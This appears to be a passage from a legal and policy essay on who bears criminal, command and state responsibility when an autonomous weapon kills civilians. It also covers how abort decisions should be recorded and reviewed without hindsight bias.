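A force can break the law without anyone in it committing a war crime. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under Additional Protocol I or the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). A prosecutor has to prove an unlawful attack. The treaties describe that crime as an act, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack, but the operator in the example took no action.

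Most national criminal laws treat a failure to act like an act if the person had a legal duty to prevent the harm. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* compares the operator to someone who lets another person drown when they could easily have saved them. A lifeguard is a closer comparison, because many countries impose no duty to rescue on ordinary bystanders. The operator's duty would come from the rule that attackers must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

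Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to repress grave breaches, the most serious violations, even when they result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute has no such general rule because its drafters could not agree on the terms of a proposed provision on omissions and dropped it. Lawyers still dispute whether the ICC could convict someone for failing to stop an attack. The legal basis for trying the operator is therefore less certain at the ICC than in a national court whose law covers omissions.

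If the operator also activated the munition, a prosecutor could charge that act instead. But the prosecutor would have to show what the operator knew at activation, for example that refugees were already using the road. Proof that the operator saw the children ten minutes later would not be enough.

### What the operator knew and intended

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Protocol requires the person to act "wilfully". The ICRC and international tribunals read that word as including recklessness, which means seeing a risk and consciously taking it. The table assumes that a court accepts liability for omissions.

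| What was in the operator's mind | War crime under the Protocol? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Saw civilians and wanted them dead | Yes | Yes |
| Did not want them dead, but was practically certain the munition would hit them | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a serious risk that they were civilians and accepted it | Yes, on the usual reading | Probably not, but lawyers disagree |
| Never considered the risk | No | No |

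Bo thinks some failures to stop these weapons will probably be reckless or negligent, which would put them in the last two rows. An operator who notices two small figures, thinks they are probably soldiers sitting down and lets the attack continue might therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

The operator may also have been willing to let the munition strike whatever matched its profile, without particularly wanting to hit civilians. Neither treaty defines a separate war crime of attacking without distinguishing between soldiers and civilians, so international judges have treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, as the ICC did in 2019 when it convicted the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. Bo thinks this is an awkward fit, because someone who aims at nothing in particular has not aimed at civilians.

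Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it means they lacked the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. An operator who honestly believed a truck carried soldiers did not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief was careless. The operator's armed force may still have broken IHL, which requires such beliefs to be reasonable, and judges may doubt that the operator really believed something without evidence. But an operator who saw a family and thought the law allowed attacks on soldiers' relatives made a mistake of law, which generally does not excuse anyone.

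*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) reports that some states make certain war crimes punishable when committed negligently, while others handle negligence through military discipline or administrative penalties. Negligence is hard to prove if the display hid the danger or the training encouraged operators to trust the software.

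### When the operator had no real chance to intervene

It is unfair to convict someone for failing to do the impossible, and most national systems, like the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, require that the accused was able to perform the duty. If five munitions dived at five trucks at once and the operator had time to check only one, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the operator knew who was in the other four or could have found out. The operator could have stopped all five munitions by pressing one button, but without evidence that any of the trucks carried civilians, the law would not clearly have required it.

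Unpredictable behaviour raises a similar problem, because an operator has neither intent nor knowledge if an unforeseeable software fault sends the munition into a clinic. Bo and colleagues want states to sort possible accidents into those that testing and training should have revealed and those they could not have. Otherwise, a force can describe almost any error as unforeseeable.

An operator who could not act has a weak excuse if they caused the problem themselves, for example by muting the alerts to take a personal call. They have a stronger one if the commander assigned them too many weapons or the designers timed the alert too late. An investigation should therefore establish whether the operator could have acted and, if not, why.

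### What commanders answer for

A commander who orders the munition over a road knowing that it will hit refugees may be guilty as a direct participant in the crime, whatever the operator does. Command responsibility is a separate form of liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

Article 87 of the Protocol requires states to make commanders prevent, stop and report breaches. Under Article 86, superiors remain responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures within their power. Article 28 of the Rome Statute goes further and covers military commanders who "should have known" of the crimes. Both Article 86 and Article 28 require less guilty knowledge of the commander than of the person who commits the crime.

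A commander could be liable under either article if they read three reports of an operator deliberately letting munitions hit civilians and left that operator at the console. But command responsibility is hard to apply when the operator is innocent. Alessandra Spadaro, an international lawyer, explains that it requires a human subordinate who has committed a punishable crime, and that controlling a weapon is different from controlling a person. If the munition hit the family because of an error the operator could not see, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent.

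Some lawyers would close the accountability gap by treating the weapon itself as a subordinate, but that would mean asking whether the weapon had a guilty mind and how to punish it. It is simpler to examine the commander's own choices. Bo and colleagues describe a proposal under which a commander could be negligent for ignoring a software update that would have made the weapon more accurate.

Courts also allow for what a commander could realistically do. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They held that a list of measures he could in theory have taken did not prove he had acted unreasonably. A commander who had limited where the weapon could operate, trained the operator and investigated earlier errors would have a similar defence.

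Software developers are even harder to convict. The most suitable charge is helping someone else commit a war crime, and the Rome Statute requires the helper to have acted for the purpose of facilitating it. A programmer who wrote a poor truck classifier years earlier, in another country, will rarely have had that purpose.

### Why the state remains responsible

A state can be responsible even if criminal trials end with no conviction and nobody identifies a guilty individual. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, and it may owe compensation for violations. Bo and colleagues point out that the state is also responsible for omissions and for how it divides tasks among designers, planners, commanders and operators. If each of them relied on somebody else to check whether refugees used the road, the state can't avoid responsibility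 by showing that no single person was in charge of checking.

However, the state is liable for a death only if someone shows that it broke a rule, and lawyers disagree about when unintended harm from an autonomous weapon counts as a breach. Governments sometimes pay compensation without settling that question. In 1996 the United States, without accepting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down their airliner.

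Heller argues that gaps in accountability are an objection to autonomous weapons only if they are larger than those that already exist, since soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody can neatly compare the two gaps, because people and machines produce many errors together, and that we should not accept the existing gap. Heller's comparison is a fair test of whether these weapons make matters worse. But the family in the truck should still receive an explanation and compensation, and a state that chose to use the weapon can provide both even if every individual acted innocently.

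### Stopping an attack that should have continued

An operator who wrongly spares a truck full of soldiers commits no war crime, because IHL never obliges anyone to attack. Any charge would fall under national military law. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, for instance, punishes disobeying lawful orders and neglecting duties. Article 99 covers misbehaviour before the enemy, including wilfully failing to do one's utmost to engage an enemy one has a duty to engage.

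These offences allow for honest error. American military law does not treat someone as derelict if they tried earnestly but lacked the ability, and its manual gives the example of a recruit who fails a shooting test. An operator who stopped the attack after misreading a blurred picture may need more training, but has not wilfully failed to fight. An operator who stopped it to spite the commander, or who ignored clear orders to protect the patrol, has a much weaker defence.

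The families of the three dead soldiers may have little chance of a court hearing. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1950 Feres decision generally bars them from suing the government for deaths connected with military service. The force's own inquiry may therefore be their only account of what happened, so protecting operators from punishment must not involve hiding the facts.

Punishment can also distort decisions. Suppose a force disciplines operators for one in five wrong stops but only one in 50 wrong attacks, with the same penalty for each. An operator who cared only about avoiding punishment would stop an attack only if the target had more than a 91% chance of being protected, since 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) is about 0.91. The commander may have wanted a threshold of 10%. Even disciplining every wrong attack would lower the operator's threshold only to about 17%. To reach 10%, the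 force would also have to punish fewer wrong stops or impose lighter penalties for them. Real operators care about more than punishment, but it is likely to influence them.

One remedy is a written promise that the force will not punish an operator who stops an attack in good faith. American aviation has a partial precedent. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator normally waives the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. The system has collected more than a million reports, which suggests that protection makes people more willing to admit errors, but does not prove that it improves their decisions. Stopping an attack can also leave a patrol without support, a risk that reporting a mistake does not carry.

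The promise could also encourage operators to stop whenever they feel uneasy, or protect someone who simply refuses to fight. A force can limit that danger by requiring an honest reason based on something the operator saw or heard, and by keeping the right to retrain or reassign the operator. The protection should be broad for a munition that can circle and attack again. It should be narrower for a ship's gun, where one mistaken stop may kill the crew, and cover only stops that follow the captain's criteria or respond to clear evidence. No published trial shows how such a promise affects operators of autonomous weapons, but a force could run the same drills before and after introducing it and count both kinds of error.

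### Blaming the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people often blame the operator for events the operator barely controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation, where regulators consider an autopilot to be working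 correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the certified system has not malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame. A force could leave its operators to blame in the same way if it certified a munition because it allows 18 seconds for an override, without considering how many munitions dive at once.

Her argument concerns how the public and the press assign blame, not legal liability, and her cases are civilian. She also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, and an operator who isn't held accountable has less reason to look carefully. Three Mile Island also supports holding operators accountable, since the reactor would have suffered much less damage if they had left the pumps running.

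A later case shows that both sides can be right. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. American safety investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

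The driver could have acted and didn't, so it was fair to hold her responsible. But it was unfair to treat her conduct as the whole explanation, because Uber knew that people lose concentration when they watch a machine and still left one person to do it alone. An operator should likewise answer for failing to act on what the display showed when there was time. The commander should answer for the operator's workload, and the state for buying a weapon whose display hid the danger. Dividing responsibility this way still gives the operator a reason to be careful.

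### What the record must contain

An investigator can divide responsibility this way only if the force has kept evidence of the operator's situation. The record should contain:

- the picture, labels and alerts on the operator's screen, with the same quality and delay;
- the time left before the last abort point at each stage;
- the abort criteria, target profile, limits and software version in force;
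- the other weapons and alerts the operator was handling;
- each command, when the operator sent it, when the weapon received it and what the weapon did;
- the operator's reason for stopping the attack or letting it continue.

Recording the operator's screen matters because the weapon's original video may be much sharper than what the operator saw. A reviewer who sees children in the sharper version may wrongly conclude that the operator saw them too. The clocks on the weapon and the console also need to agree, or a command sent in time but delayed in transit may look as though the operator sent it too late.

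The system should automatically record everything except the operator's reason for the decision. An operator with three seconds left can't type it, but can say "small figures, stopping" into a microphone. The operator should give a fuller statement soon after the mission, before learning who was in the targeted truck, because that knowledge may change what they remember.

When an operator lets an attack continue, the log records no command, so approval looks the same as inattention. The system can record whether the operator opened the video or moved the camera. Where there is time, the operator could also press a key to show that they have seen the target. For a ship's gun, this step could use up the only seconds available.

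Bo and colleagues report that the United States and Britain expect automatic records to make investigations easier. That is plausible, but machine-learning software may show only its inputs and outputs, not how it produced those outputs. Investigators outside the armed forces also depend on governments to share the data. A force should therefore store the records where the unit under investigation cannot alter them, and let technical experts from outside the unit examine them. Bo and colleagues conclude that states should not deploy a weapon that makes it impossible to trace what people did.

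### Reviewing the decision without hindsight

Under the Rendulic rule, a court must judge the operator by the situation at the time, but people find that difficult once they know the result. *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) reports an experiment in which 112 anaesthetists assessed the care in cases where patients had suffered harm. When the researchers changed only the severity of the harm in some cases, from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

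Reviewers of an abort decision should therefore watch the record at its original speed and write down their judgement before learning what happened next. The force can mix the recording with others in which the target was lawful. It can also put trained operators through the same 18 seconds in a simulator. If eight out of ten let the attack continue, the display or the time limit is a more likely cause than one operator's carelessness. Operators in a simulator usually expect a trick, though, so they may do better than on a real mission.

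A review can avoid hindsight and still find fault. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People had chosen the target, mistaking an aid worker's car for one carrying explosives. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but he thought only somebody looking for one would notice. That may be fair to the individuals, but it doesn't explain why nobody had the job of looking. He recommended steps against confirmation bias and better checks for civilians before a strike.

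A force may need several kinds of inquiry, including a criminal investigation to establish whether someone committed an offence and a safety investigation to find technical faults. Bo and colleagues particularly emphasise routine administrative investigations, which can reveal failures spread across many people. They also report complaints that internal inquiries favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident in isolation. Investigators should therefore interview people who live near the road and compare the strike with earlier ones.

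The findings have to reach whoever sets the limits for the next mission. If the records show that a careful check takes 20 seconds instead of 15, the commander can make the munitions circle longer or give each operator fewer of them. If operators keep sparing troop trucks because farmers use the same tarpaulins, the crew needs a better way to tell troop trucks from farm trucks, rather than an instruction to be bolder. If the weapon repeatedly selects civilian trucks, the commander should narrow its profile or stop using it on that road, even if the operators have caught every error so far. The order for the next mission should state what has changed and why, and the commander should not activate the weapon under the old limits while a known fault remains.
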